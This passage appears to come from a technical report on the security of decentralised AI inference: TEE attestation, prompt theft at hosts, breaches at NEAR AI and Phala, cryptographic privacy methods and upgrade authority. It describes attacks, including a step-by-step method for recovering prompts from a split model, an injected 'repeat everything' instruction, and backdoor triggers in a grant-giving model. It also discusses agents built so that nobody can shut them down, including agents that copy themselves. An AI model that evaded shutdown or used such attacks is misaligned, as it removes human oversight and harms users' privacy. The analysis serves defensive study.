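Meta could pay for a thorough audit, but most attested hosts have had far less scrutiny. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encrypted service, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack. Miller also knows of no such host that pays outsiders to report flaws in its private inference. Trail of Bits expects other TEE systems to repeat the mistakes it found at WhatsApp, so similar gaps probably exist at hosts that nobody has examined as closely.

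### Back doors in plain sight

Even when a measurement is complete and matches the published code exactly, that code can still give the operator access. In May 2026, Miller's registry recorded this problem in the models that Phala hosted itself and offered through a gateway called RedPill. The models ran on a development version of the operating system that included a remote-login server. A start-up script installed a key supplied by the operator, who could then log in with full administrator rights.

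The measurement included the script, so the attestation quotes were accurate. The hashes would have matched, so the problem could only have been noticed by reading the code. Switching to the production version of the same system, which has no remote login, would have closed the back door, but Phala had not done so when the registry checked on 5 May.

The registry assigns each host a stage based on such reviews. Stage 1 requires, among other things, an on-chain record of attested configurations, code that outsiders can rebuild and measure, notice of upgrades, and no back doors or debugging access. Hosts that fall short are at Stage 0.

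| Service | Stage in May 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI, used with hermes | 1 | Public record of configuration changes; hermes rejects unreviewed ones |
| Tinfoil | 1 | Settings under the operator's control don't affect the prompt's path |
| Phala's own models on RedPill | 0 | Remote login for the operator |
| Chutes models on RedPill | 0 | No GPU evidence or configuration hash |
| Venice | 0 to 1 | Depends on the host behind it; Venice's instructions for AI agents omit the standard checks |

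The stages rely on human judgement because automated tests can't detect a back door. The registry's daily program tested 22 models, and only one, on Venice, passed every check required of it. Some of the others were offline or had changed names. Four NEAR AI models failed because the test couldn't confirm the attestation of the machine behind the gateway. None of Tinfoil's six models returned usable evidence, although a manual review had placed Tinfoil at Stage 1. A model can therefore fail because its host is insecure or because the test is incompatible with the host.

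Development settings were still a problem in November 2026. Miller reports that a Phala server involved in a breach that month was running in a mode that bypassed its protections, and that an outside developer had reported similar problems before. Stage 1 doesn't rule out ordinary bugs either, since attackers exploited a flaw in NEAR AI's measured code the same month. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* excludes application vulnerabilities from what its protected containers cover.

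People who read the code can also miss problems. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, missed a flaw in Venice's encryption that another researcher reported in November. Publishing source code lets outsiders look for a back door, but the case for trusting a run depends on someone having checked the code carefully enough.

### The effect on speed

TEEs slow a GPU down mainly by encrypting its communication with the CPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found almost no effect on the GPU's arithmetic, but each instruction to start a piece of work took about 12 microseconds longer. When the vLLM server ran Qwen3.5-9B, it sent about 185 such instructions per decoding step. This added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third.

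Servers can avoid most of this by sending many instructions as one bundle. They also have to copy each new token back to the processor in the background, because in confidential mode the GPU otherwise stops until the copy finishes. With these changes, the loss on a single GPU nearly disappears.

| GPU | Model | Software | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × H100 | Mistral-7B | Not specified | 15.0% |
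| 1 × H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not specified | 17.5% |
| 1 × B200 | Qwen3-8B | Standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| 1 × B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | Modified SGLang | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| 8 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Modified SGLang | About 3%; 14% for short answers |
| B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | Modified SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |

Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla's Anonym report the H100 results in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). The paper gives losses of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the slower speed, whereas the table gives them relative to normal speed. NVIDIA ran the B300 tests itself, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so both teams had reason to tune their systems well. A host that uses standard software may lose much more.

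Using several GPUs adds overhead that better software can't remove, because the GPUs also encrypt the data they exchange. This overhead matters most when they process a prompt together and generate only a short answer. Qwen2.5-32B can run on one GPU, which avoids this overhead.

The closest match to the 4,096-token request is Qwen2.5-72B's worst result, a 6.5% loss with prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024. That loss would raise the GPU rental from 0.07 cents to about 0.075 cents. Based on the H100 figures, the rental would rise to around 0.085 cents, and the first token would take 22% to 28% longer to appear. Confidential mode therefore adds between 0.005 and 0.015 cents to the request, compared with about 0.03 cents for an approximate check by rerunning it and 6.4 cents for Solberg's proof.

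## Confidentiality of prompts and weights

Of the methods described so far, only a TEE is designed to hide a prompt from the operator of the machine that runs the model. The operator of an ordinary node can copy every prompt and still supply a valid proof of inference. Rerunning a request to check the answer also exposes the prompt to auditors.

Most hosts therefore ask users to trust a promise. Many offer a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which they agree not to store prompts or answers after replying. Before a security company set a trap in 2026, users had little evidence of how often hosts broke this promise.

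### Secrets planted in two million prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports on an experiment at Dragos, the security company where Moore is chief research officer. Between July and November, Moore's team sent about two million prompts containing bait to AI hosts. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, the bait in each prompt was a one-time web link, a fake login and a real key to an empty account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Each piece of bait appeared in only one prompt to one host, so if anyone opened a link or tried a key, the team knew which prompt had leaked.

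Attackers copied prompts from at least three hosting providers. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that, in the worst case, they stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to AWS. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* adds that they searched the accounts for stored files and passwords. Some of the stolen secrets came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore takes this as a sign that the attackers copied traffic as it entered the provider's systems. None of the three providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

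Some resellers on an inference marketplace read and stored prompts using the marketplace's standard logging tools. Moore's team discovered this by sending identical requests containing secrets to the same model through different resellers and noting which routes led to someone using those secrets.

Privacy settings often had no effect. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened links from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention. The laboratory's systems also opened links in prompts sent to some American hosts that resold its models. One planted link turned up in an internal company chat in China. In Moore's words, "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The first company may respect the setting and still pass the prompt to another that doesn't. Moore's team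 mapped about 2,000 routes that prompts took, and hundreds included a system the team couldn't identify.

Use of the keys is strong evidence of theft, since nobody has a legitimate reason to try a key from someone else's prompt. An opened link is weaker evidence, because an automatic safety filter might also open links. But some visits came months after the request, so someone must have stored those links. The experiment could detect only people who used a planted key or opened a planted link, so the count of three compromised providers is a minimum.

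Other prompts pass through relays that nobody has vetted. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes an experiment in which researchers set up weak relays on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. Other people found the relays and routed about two billion tokens through them. This traffic included 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex and exposed 99 credentials.

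Most of the hosts Dragos tested were conventional companies with ordinary servers, so the experiment doesn't show whether decentralised hosts leak more or less than conventional ones. But an anonymous node operator has the same access to prompts and less reputation to lose.

The gateway OpenRouter removed three providers in response to the experiment. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them, and other accounts disagree about which they were. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita, and says Atlas Cloud withdrew its models voluntarily. Miller says the three were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. OpenRouter says the breach didn't involve its own systems. It withdrew the Zero Data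 Retention label from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution, and plans to run its own tests like Moore's.

Together AI and Novita have both disclosed leaks with ordinary causes. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential for a code repository, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July. Novita misconfigured its routing, which sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service between 28 May and 11 November.

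### Two breaches at attested hosts

Attested hosts are supposed to replace such promises with a technical guarantee, but attackers broke into two of them in the same few weeks.

In early November 2026, an attacker ran code inside one of NEAR AI's protected machines. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) traces the breach to a flaw in SGLang, the program serving the model on that machine. SGLang has administrative functions that should require a password. According to Miller, NEAR AI had never set one, and a bug in its own proxy program let an outside request reach those functions.

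On 8 November, the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also moved on to other systems and downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users from a system behind a discontinued chat service. From an older deployment outside the TEE, the attacker obtained the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents. Logs also exposed two customers' access keys. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored conversations or uploaded files. The Block reports that NEAR AI paused its cloud service during the investigation. The company then fixed the flaw on all servers and replaced its credentials.

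The TEE hardware worked as designed. It protects data from the host and the operator, but this attacker was running code inside the TEE, where the prompts are readable. A client that completed all seven attestation checks would probably have noticed nothing wrong, because the machine's measurement matched the published software, which contained the flaw.

Because the code was public, outsiders had come close to preventing the breach. teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every version of the server software since July. In August it noted that the administrative functions needed no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy protected them from outside requests. It missed that one of the functions could run code and that the proxy had a bug. NEAR AI had still not set a password when the attack happened.

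The protection was not in force on the Phala server that the attacker reached. ENTER.CO dates the breach to 21 and 22 October and says it may have continued until 8 November. The server handled OpenRouter's requests for a DeepSeek model. The attacker also took application credentials from the affected virtual machines. Miller explains that the attack relied on breaking into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which is outside the TEE. That access should not have been enough to read prompts, but the server was running in a developer bypass mode. Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

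A client that required valid evidence for the production software might have refused to send prompts to Phala's server. But the affected customers sent their requests through OpenRouter, so they could not run the checks themselves. At NEAR AI, even a careful client would have been exposed, though only for requests that passed through the one compromised server.

### The missing check in Venice's encryption

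Venice resells attested inference with end-to-end encryption, which should prevent Venice from reading the conversations it passes on. In November 2026, a researcher who writes as KTibow reported a weakness in this scheme. The TEE encrypts each answer with a public key that arrives with the request. In Venice's format, this key travels outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites it every time. An insider, or someone who broke into Venice's servers, could insert their own key and read the answer.

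The prompt is also at risk. KTibow pointed out that Venice or Phala could add an instruction to repeat everything so far, and the model's answer would then contain the whole conversation. NEAR AI designed the message format, and Phala still supports it.

The fourth attestation check ensures that the client encrypts its prompt for a genuine TEE. Venice's format has no equivalent check that lets the TEE verify that the key it received belongs to the user. If someone replaced the key in transit, the TEE would process the request correctly but encrypt the answer for the wrong person. If the client encrypted its key and the whole conversation together as one message, nobody could replace the key or add an instruction in transit unnoticed.

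### Recovering prompts from a split model

Splitting a model between several machines, as Parallax does, may seem to hide the prompt, since most of the machines receive only lists of numbers. But the numbers for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the weights are public, the owner of a machine in the middle can recover the prompt one token at a time:

1. Run each token in the vocabulary through the layers that come before the machine, and see which one produces the numbers received for the first position.
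2. Keep that token, and try every token in the second position.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

Qwen2.5-32B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so recovering a 4,080-token prompt one token at a time would take at most 620 million trials. For a machine halfway through the model, these trials would take roughly ten hours on one GPU and cost $24 at SGLang's prompt-processing speed. An attacker who tried the most likely tokens first would need far fewer trials.

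The attack works only if different tokens produce clearly different numbers, and they do. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) recovered prompts from the intermediate values of several models with nearly perfect accuracy, even when the values had been shuffled to disguise them. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect in models' final scores. Among 50,000 random three-token sequences run through each of several Llama and Qwen models, the closest two had scores that differed by 2,909 in total, whereas rounding changed the scores for the same sequence by at most 10.9.

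The first machine in the chain receives the prompt's tokens and the last produces the answer's tokens, unless the user's own computer handles those steps. The operators of these two machines can therefore read those tokens without this attack.

### Computing on a hidden prompt

Two cryptographic methods let servers run a model on a prompt that they can't read. The first, secure multi-party computation, splits every number into shares held by two or more servers. Suppose a user wants to hide the number 7 and does all arithmetic modulo 101. The user sends a random number, such as 64, to one server and 44 to the other, because 64 + 44 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 7. Neither share reveals anything by itself. To multiply the hidden number by a public weight of 3, each server multiplies its share by 3. The results are 91 and 31, which add up to 122, or 21 modulo 101, the same as 3 × 7.

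Other steps are harder. Attention multiplies hidden numbers by each other, and

(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

contains two terms that combine one server's share with the other's. The servers have to exchange messages to calculate these terms without revealing their shares. Functions such as the exponential also require messages, and this communication accounts for much of the cost.

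Pal and colleagues made some additions to SIGMA, a system for two servers, and timed it on Llama-2-7B with a 128-token prompt. It took 22 seconds to generate one token and 38 minutes to generate 100. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights and tokens, the 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B would take about 15 hours, and renting the two GPUs would cost roughly $70.

The second method, homomorphic encryption, needs only one server. The user encrypts the prompt so that adding or multiplying the encrypted numbers gives the encrypted form of the correct result. The server never has the key, and there are no other servers for it to collude with. Pal and colleagues cite the THOR system, which takes about ten minutes to pass 128 tokens once through BERT-Base, which has only 110 million weights. By the same kind of estimate, one pass of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B would take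 about two months.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) reports a newer two-server design that is 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, with each server doing no more computing than ordinary inference requires. The user can also verify the answer with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. For Llama 2-70B, the user's device needs 179 MB of storage, compared with 140 GB to run the model locally. If two servers ran the Qwen2.5-32B request at SGLang's speed, the GPU time would cost about 0.14 cents, or more if the GPUs had to wait for messages.

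| Method | Measured on | Cost | What the user must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption (THOR) | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | About 10 minutes per pass | The encryption is secure |
| Two servers (SIGMA with Pal and colleagues' additions) | Llama-2-7B, 128-token prompt | 22 seconds per new token | The servers don't collude |
| Two servers (Gupta and colleagues) | Comparison with SIGMA | 11–14 times faster than SIGMA | The servers don't collude |
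| TEE | Qwen3-30B-A3B on an H100 | 17.5% less throughput | The chip, its location and the code are secure |

The assumption that the two servers do not collude is a problem in open markets, where one person can run both under different names. If one person controls 10% of the servers and the market picks two at random, that person gets both shares of 1% of prompts. A user who sends 100 prompts, each to a new pair, has a 63% chance of having at least one exposed. Penalties are unlikely to deter collusion, because servers that combine their shares still return the right answer, so an auditor has no wrong answer to detect.

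### Using a hidden prompt to check the model

Pal and colleagues also use the hidden prompt to check that the server is running the right model. The user inserts three test tokens at random positions and sets the model's attention so that they don't affect the real prompt. The user compares the model's scores for these tokens with a list that a trusted party calculated in advance. Since the server can't tell the test tokens from the others, it can't run the right model on those alone. In a 4,080-token prompt, the chance of guessing all three positions is about 1 in 11 billion.

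The scores can reveal small changes to the model. They differed by at least 3,499 for an 8-bit copy and by at least 471 after a single step of extra training. Pal and colleagues suggest a threshold of 15 to 20, above the 10.9 that rounding can cause.

A dishonest server can still skip some of the work, because secure multi-party computation lets it see how many tokens there are and process only some of them. If it picks half at random, it has a 1 in 8 chance per pass of including all three test tokens. In a second version of the check, the user therefore alters every prompt token slightly, choosing from 100 possible alterations. A small trained program then identifies the alteration from the model's output. On a one-billion-weight Llama model, the program was right about 99% of the time.

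That accuracy is too low for the rule proposed by Pal and colleagues, under which the user accepts an answer only if every token passes. If errors are independent, an honest server would fail about 72% of the time with a 128-token prompt and almost always with 4,080 tokens. The user would have to tolerate some errors, which would again allow a dishonest server to skip some tokens.

With SIGMA, this version of the check was about 15 times as fast as zkLLM, the 2024 proof system. Solberg's prover has since achieved a larger speedup over zkLLM, so speed is no longer a reason to prefer the check to a proof. The check's remaining advantage is that the servers never see the prompt.

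### Closed weights on other people's machines

Both two-server designs assume that the weights are public. If a company places secret weights on someone else's machine, a single theft can permanently expose the whole model, whereas a stolen prompt exposes one request. Over a link of 100 megabytes a second, the machine's operator could copy a model the size of Qwen2.5-32B in about 11 minutes. The operator could then sell access to the copy or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the owner could not update or withdraw it.

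Encrypting a model's weights on disk doesn't stop an operator who runs the model from copying them, because an ordinary GPU needs the decrypted weights. Operators can be required to put down a deposit that they lose if caught stealing, but this helps only if someone notices the theft. An operator who copies the weights can go on answering requests correctly. Splitting the model's layers between operators slows the theft, but on an open network an attacker can join repeatedly under new names and collect the missing layers.

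The owner could also split the weights into secret shares. Each multiplication by a weight would then involve two hidden numbers, which is slower than multiplying a hidden number by a public one, and a model does billions of these multiplications per token. Gupta and colleagues designed their faster protocol for open-weight models, whose weights are public.

That leaves the TEE as the practical option. The owner distributes the weights in encrypted form and releases the key only to a machine that passes attestation. TEE weaknesses are more serious for weights than for prompts, because one successful attack is enough to steal the weights. The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs a tiny fraction of the cost of training a commercial model. An intruder who runs code inside the TEE, as at NEAR AI, may be able to read the weights along with the prompts.

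Some information leaks even if the hardware is secure. Customers can train their own model on the answers, and some proofs of inference, including Solberg's, gradually reveal the weights.

An owner can reduce the risk by releasing the key only to machines in buildings it trusts, but the arrangement is then close to an ordinary contract with a cloud company.

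## Who can change or stop a deployed model

A proof or an attestation quote describes a system at one moment. Someone with the right key may later replace the program, the weights or the settings. The keys or votes that can authorise such changes are the system's upgrade authority. Tamper resistance depends on who holds that authority, how fast they can use it and whether outsiders learn of a change before it takes effect.

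### One contract, with and without controllers

Suppose a developer stores the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 in an Internet Computer contract and lets the model approve small grants from a shared fund. Every contract has a list of controllers, who can upgrade or delete it. At first the developer is the only controller. The Internet Computer guide *Trust in canisters* gives this arrangement its lowest trust rating, because one person can change the code at any time, and so change how the fund is spent. The 13 nodes that run the contract would not prevent this, since they would run the new code just as they ran the old.

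Users can at least check the current code. The network publishes a hash of each contract's program, so anyone can build the program from the published source and compare hashes. This works only if the same source always produces the same file. The hash doesn't cover weights that the developer uploaded as data, so the user also has to look in the source for a function that can replace them. The network keeps a record of at least the 20 most recent changes to a contract, and a user who wants a longer history has to save it.

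The developer can then share control or give it up:

| Controller | What it takes to change the code | What users still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | One key | Whether the developer is honest and keeps the key safe |
| A group with joint approval | Agreement of the required number | Whether the members are independent |
| Coin holders | A successful vote, weighted by coins | Who owns the coins |
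| Nobody | No controller can do it | Whether the code is good enough to keep forever |

A coin vote offers little protection if a few wallets hold most of the stake, as in many Bittensor subnets.

The developer can remove all control by emptying the list of controllers or naming a "black hole" contract as the only controller. The black hole accepts no upgrade instructions, but it lets anyone look up details such as how much computing credit the contract has left. A contract that lists only itself as controller looks equally fixed, but its code may contain a command to replace itself, so users have to read the source code to check.

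The coin holders who govern the whole Internet Computer can vote to uninstall even a contract without controllers, though according to the guide, this is expected only in exceptional circumstances. The contract also stops if nobody pays for its computation.

### Other ways to change what users get

Contract controllers are relatively easy to check because the network lists them. Most deployments also depend on other parties, who may be harder to identify:

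| Layer | Who can change it | What a malicious change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chain software | Coin voters, or a few key holders | Alter the rules for every contract |
| Key-management service | Its operator | Release secrets to a different program |
| Container registry | Anyone with write access | Supply a different program under the same name |
| Gateway | Its operator | Send prompts to another model |
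| Website | The site's operator or host | Leave out the checks that protect the user |
| Software package | Anyone with the publishing credentials | Steal keys from the user's own computer |

A key-management service holds the secrets that a TEE needs and releases them when the machine passes attestation. In May 2026, Miller's registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, criticised Phala's service for having no upgrade log and no outside review. The service also identified programs by tags, which are names such as "latest" that the owner of a container registry can point to a different program at any time. Identifying programs by their hashes would prevent such a switch.

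NEAR AI had a blockchain contract for its key-management service, but the fields meant to describe the service were empty, so outsiders couldn't trace the origin of the service's root key.

A website can undermine strong guarantees elsewhere in a system. For example, a web page can check the Internet Computer's signatures, but whoever controls the site can replace that page with one that skips the check and still shows a green tick.

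### Phala's June 2026 incident

Phala Cloud rents out protected virtual machines. A customer can add a pre-launch script, which runs with full rights inside the machine just before the customer's programs start. The script can read the secrets the machine has decrypted.

Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that parts of its management interface looked up a machine by its ID without checking who owned it, so anyone who knew the ID could replace the script. An AI coding assistant had helped write the code and used a simpler lookup that skipped the ownership check. The code passed Phala's tests because the function worked, and the company's reviewers also missed the problem.

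On 31 May 2026, an attacker practised on their own machines for about seven hours, then changed a customer's machine for the first time at 22:26 UTC. They then ran two automated rounds against 170 and 165 IDs, sending only three to five requests a minute to avoid notice. Saving a new script restarts the machine, so the attacker's script ran immediately and sent secrets to an outside server. The script reached about 100 machines.

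A customer reported something odd at 14:47 the next day, more than 16 hours after the first change. Phala's own monitoring had raised no alarm. The company fixed the flaw within an hour, and six minutes later it had stopped every affected machine and restored the original scripts.

The attacker didn't need to break the TEE hardware. Attestation could have exposed the change if the measurement covered the script, as it did on the models that Phala hosted itself. But the script ran during the restart, so by the time a client could check the new measurement, the attacker already had the secrets. To protect them, the key-management service would have had to withhold them from any machine with an unapproved script.

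Phala offers customers both off-chain and on-chain key management. The attack affected only machines that used the off-chain kind, because the others took a different path that the flaw didn't affect. This is a practical argument for putting upgrade authority on a blockchain, although Phala doesn't say how many customers had chosen on-chain key management.

Phala could undo the changes quickly because it keeps a full history of every machine's configuration. But the attacker still had the stolen secrets, so customers had to rebuild their machines and revoke every exposed password and key. Some of these credentials were for container registries, and any that allowed writing as well as reading could have let the attacker replace programs that other machines download.

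### Bittensor's theft and halt

In 2024, thieves robbed Bittensor users by attacking the software on the users' own computers. Bittensor distributes this software through PyPI, a public repository of Python packages. On 22 May, someone used leaked publishing credentials to upload a fake version 6.12.2 before the official release, according to Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024). Only one file differed from the real software, and it sent users' private keys to opentensor.io, which resembled the Opentensor Foundation's address, opentensor.ai.

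The false package also blocked the foundation from uploading the real one under the same version number. Manifold, a company that helped with the response, thinks a long-running chain upgrade may have distracted staff from the error message.

On 2 July, the thieves used the stolen keys to drain about 32,000 TAO, then worth $8 million, from wallets. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the foundation's timeline. The theft began at 19:06 UTC and staff noticed it at 19:26. At 19:41 they put the chain's validators behind a firewall, which stopped all transactions.

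Manifold and the operators of a bridge to Ethereum closed the bridge at 19:31. The thief had already moved 3,000 TAO across it, and then sent another 10,000 TAO into the closed bridge, which stayed there.

There were other losses. *JustM2J LLC v. Brewer* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, describes a lawsuit alleging that thefts on 30 May, 1 June and 2 July took a total of 61,794 TAO from 32 wallets. The lawsuit values the coins at $30.3 million, or about $490 each, roughly twice the price in the July 2024 reports. The plaintiff alleges that two former employees and a rejected job applicant used the foundation's publishing key. The court dismissed part of the case in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Alleged $30 Million Bittensor Thieves Must Face Wiretap Claims* (2025) reports that the court let the wiretap claims proceed. The court has not decided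 whether the allegations are true.

The halt probably limited the last theft, but it came a month after the first. It also showed that one organisation could stop every holder's transactions 15 minutes after noticing a problem. The chain was still stopped about 35 hours later. The foundation said the attack had not compromised the chain itself, so people had decided to stop valid transactions, rather than nodes automatically rejecting invalid ones.

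The halt helped holders whose wallets the thief hadn't reached, but a court, a government or an intruder with the same access could also stop the chain. The halt alone isn't evidence that the foundation could rewrite balances. Replacing the chain's software might allow that, and any two of the foundation's three key holders can replace it. *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* (2026) describes an official procedure with more checks, in which the three key holders propose upgrades and the 12 validators with the most stake vote on them.

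The dispute over who is in charge continued in April 2026, when Covenant AI, which had trained a 72-billion-parameter model on Bittensor, left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports Covenant AI's claim that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves had asserted control over its subnet. Covenant AI also accused Steeves of suspending the issue of new coins to the subnet. Steeves denied having the power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

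### Immutability against repair

Removing all upgrade authority would have prevented some of these attacks, but it would also prevent repairs. If nobody could have changed NEAR AI's servers after its breach, they would still have the flaw that let an attacker run code inside a TEE. Phala fixed its own flaw with about one line of code per affected function. But the attacker had succeeded because Phala's interface made it quick to change a machine, and a route that lets an operator patch code in minutes can also let a thief tamper with it just as quickly.

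Designers can slow down or expose changes in several ways:

| Safeguard | Effect on a malicious change | Effect on an urgent repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lock: code delays each change | Gives users time to object or leave | Delays it equally | Nobody may look at pending changes |
| Notice period: the operator announces changes | Warns users if the operator is honest | Delays it, unless there is an exception for emergencies | An attacker gives no notice |
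| Public upgrade log | Makes it visible, often only afterwards | No delay | Secrets may already be gone |
| Multi-party approval | Blocks it unless enough key holders agree | Must wait for the key holders | Key holders may collude or lose keys |

A 24-hour time lock on Phala's scripts would have kept the attacker's first change from taking effect before the company fixed the flaw. But the customer might not have noticed the change while it was pending, and the attack would then have succeeded a day later. A time lock therefore needs an alert to the owner or a public log that someone reads.

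A public change can go unnoticed for weeks. Anyone could have compared the fake Bittensor package with the real code on GitHub, but the foundation took six weeks to discover it. The common precaution of waiting a week before installing updates would not have helped.

A time lock on everything would also have left Phala's flaw open for another day. One solution is to separate the power to stop a system from the power to change it, so that stops take effect immediately but new code has to wait. Someone who steals the stop key can then interrupt the service but can't read prompts or take money. But the holders of that key can still use it for censorship or extortion.

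With multi-party approval, the number of signatures matters. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. If any two of three keys can approve a change, the chance that a thief gets enough of them is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%.

Requiring all three keys lowers this to about 1 in 8,000. But if each key holder also has a 5% chance of losing their key, there is a 14% chance that nobody can make repairs. The calculation assumes that what happens to one key doesn't affect the others. Bittensor's three key holders work for the same foundation, so their arrangement may protect against one stolen laptop but would do little against a decision by their employer.

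Users need more protection from upgrades when a system stores data. Miller's registry requires notice of upgrades for Stage 1, but accepts NEAR AI's service without notice when customers use the hermes client, which blocks unreviewed versions. The service keeps no private data between requests, so customers who object to an upgrade can stop sending prompts. An enforced delay before upgrades is much more valuable for an agent with a wallet or a memory, because the new version inherits both whether or not users approve.

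### Models and agents that nobody can withdraw

Some developers want to remove human control altogether. They usually put an AI agent in a TEE, give it the keys to its own wallet and let it pay for its own computing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes an agent's intelligence autonomy from its execution autonomy, and a wallet provides neither. An agent lacks execution autonomy if an administrator can shut down its server.

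For *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed 13 developers, founders and researchers and analysed ten public talks to find out why people build such agents. Many participants trusted machines more than human managers. If only the agent has its private keys, its creators can't suddenly sell its coins and disappear. An agent can also keep applying an organisation's rules after the people who wrote them have left. No single company can close its account, and a government has no obvious person to order to hand over the agent's money.

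The same protections apply when the agent is wrong. In Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue coins and create new agents, people spammed one agent with messages about a coin until it treated the coin as its own. Agents in another participant's app posted material that violated the community's norms, and nobody could delete it. A kill switch would help in such cases, but it would also restore the human control that users wanted to avoid. Hu and colleagues consider this the central dilemma.

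Probably few agents are already unstoppable. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) cites Spore.fun, which runs on Phala's machines, as a near-extreme case whose developers can't terminate its agents. But a developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* described a kill switch that makes the server stop running an agent if the market value of its coin falls for two weeks.

Phala stopped about 100 protected machines in minutes in response to the June attack, which is further evidence against the stronger claim. A TEE can't make the host keep a machine switched on. Another interviewee expected most current agents to fail if they lost their data feeds or access to outside services.

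*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents may soon be able to fund and extend their own operation. If such an agent copied itself to several hosts, stopping one copy would leave the others running. An interviewee in the earlier study already found it very hard to prove that an agent had shut down for good.

Developers of open-weight models already have only partial control over them after release, with or without a blockchain. Alibaba can publish a corrected version of Qwen2.5-32B, but it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. If someone found a dangerous fault in the model, every host would have to decide for itself whether to stop serving it.

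Legal responsibility is less clear. Hu and Rong describe four obstacles:

- An agent may operate across many countries, so no single country's laws fully apply.
- Its technical design resists outside control.
- Punishing the person who launched it may not stop it.
- The agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it.

They add that every party involved can say another is responsible. The node operator can't see inside the TEE, for example, and the chip maker has no remote access to it. In their view, accountability disappears as one moves through these layers.

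That conclusion probably goes too far. The people who built an agent, profit from it or keep it running aren't released from responsibility just because the agent can't be a defendant. One developer told Hu and colleagues that their team remained legally responsible for an agent because they kept it running, even though someone else had launched its coin. The Bittensor lawsuit also shows that a court can hear claims against identifiable people over events on a decentralised network. But that case concerns an alleged theft by humans, so it doesn't settle who pays when an agent causes unintended harm, or what a victim can do if the person who launched the agent is anonymous. Xia and colleagues list legal frameworks for on-chain agents as an open problem.

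One option is to give the agent a legal guardian. The creator of Truth Terminal, a chatbot that gained over a million dollars in cryptocurrency through its fans, considered a charitable trust that would own the chatbot's assets, with trustees to guide its development. A court could then deal with the trustees, but this works only if the creator is willing to cooperate.

Another approach is to make agents prove that they have permission before they act. The Advanced AI Society is developing a standard for this, called "proof of control". It would rely partly on distributed ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs, according to *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026). The standard could restrain an agent only where banks, websites and other services require such a proof.

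Builders can also choose which parts to make permanent. Immutability suits simple rules that people can test thoroughly, such as a payment limit, but is a poor fit for a language model, whose mistakes may appear only after months of use. In the grant-giving contract, the developer could make the spending limit permanent, let a small group pause payments immediately, and allow coin holders to replace Qwen2.5 after a public waiting period.

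## What a correct run does not guarantee

The grant-giving model could run exactly as promised on all 13 nodes and still pay the wrong person. An applicant might hide an instruction in a proposal, and the model might follow it. Or whoever trained the model might have taught it to approve any proposal that contains a certain phrase. The answer has integrity in both cases, because integrity requires only that y = F(W, x, r), whatever the prompt x contains and however the weights W behave.

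### How outside text reaches a wallet

An agent that controls a wallet assembles a new prompt for each decision. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, write its contents as

c = (p, d, k, h),

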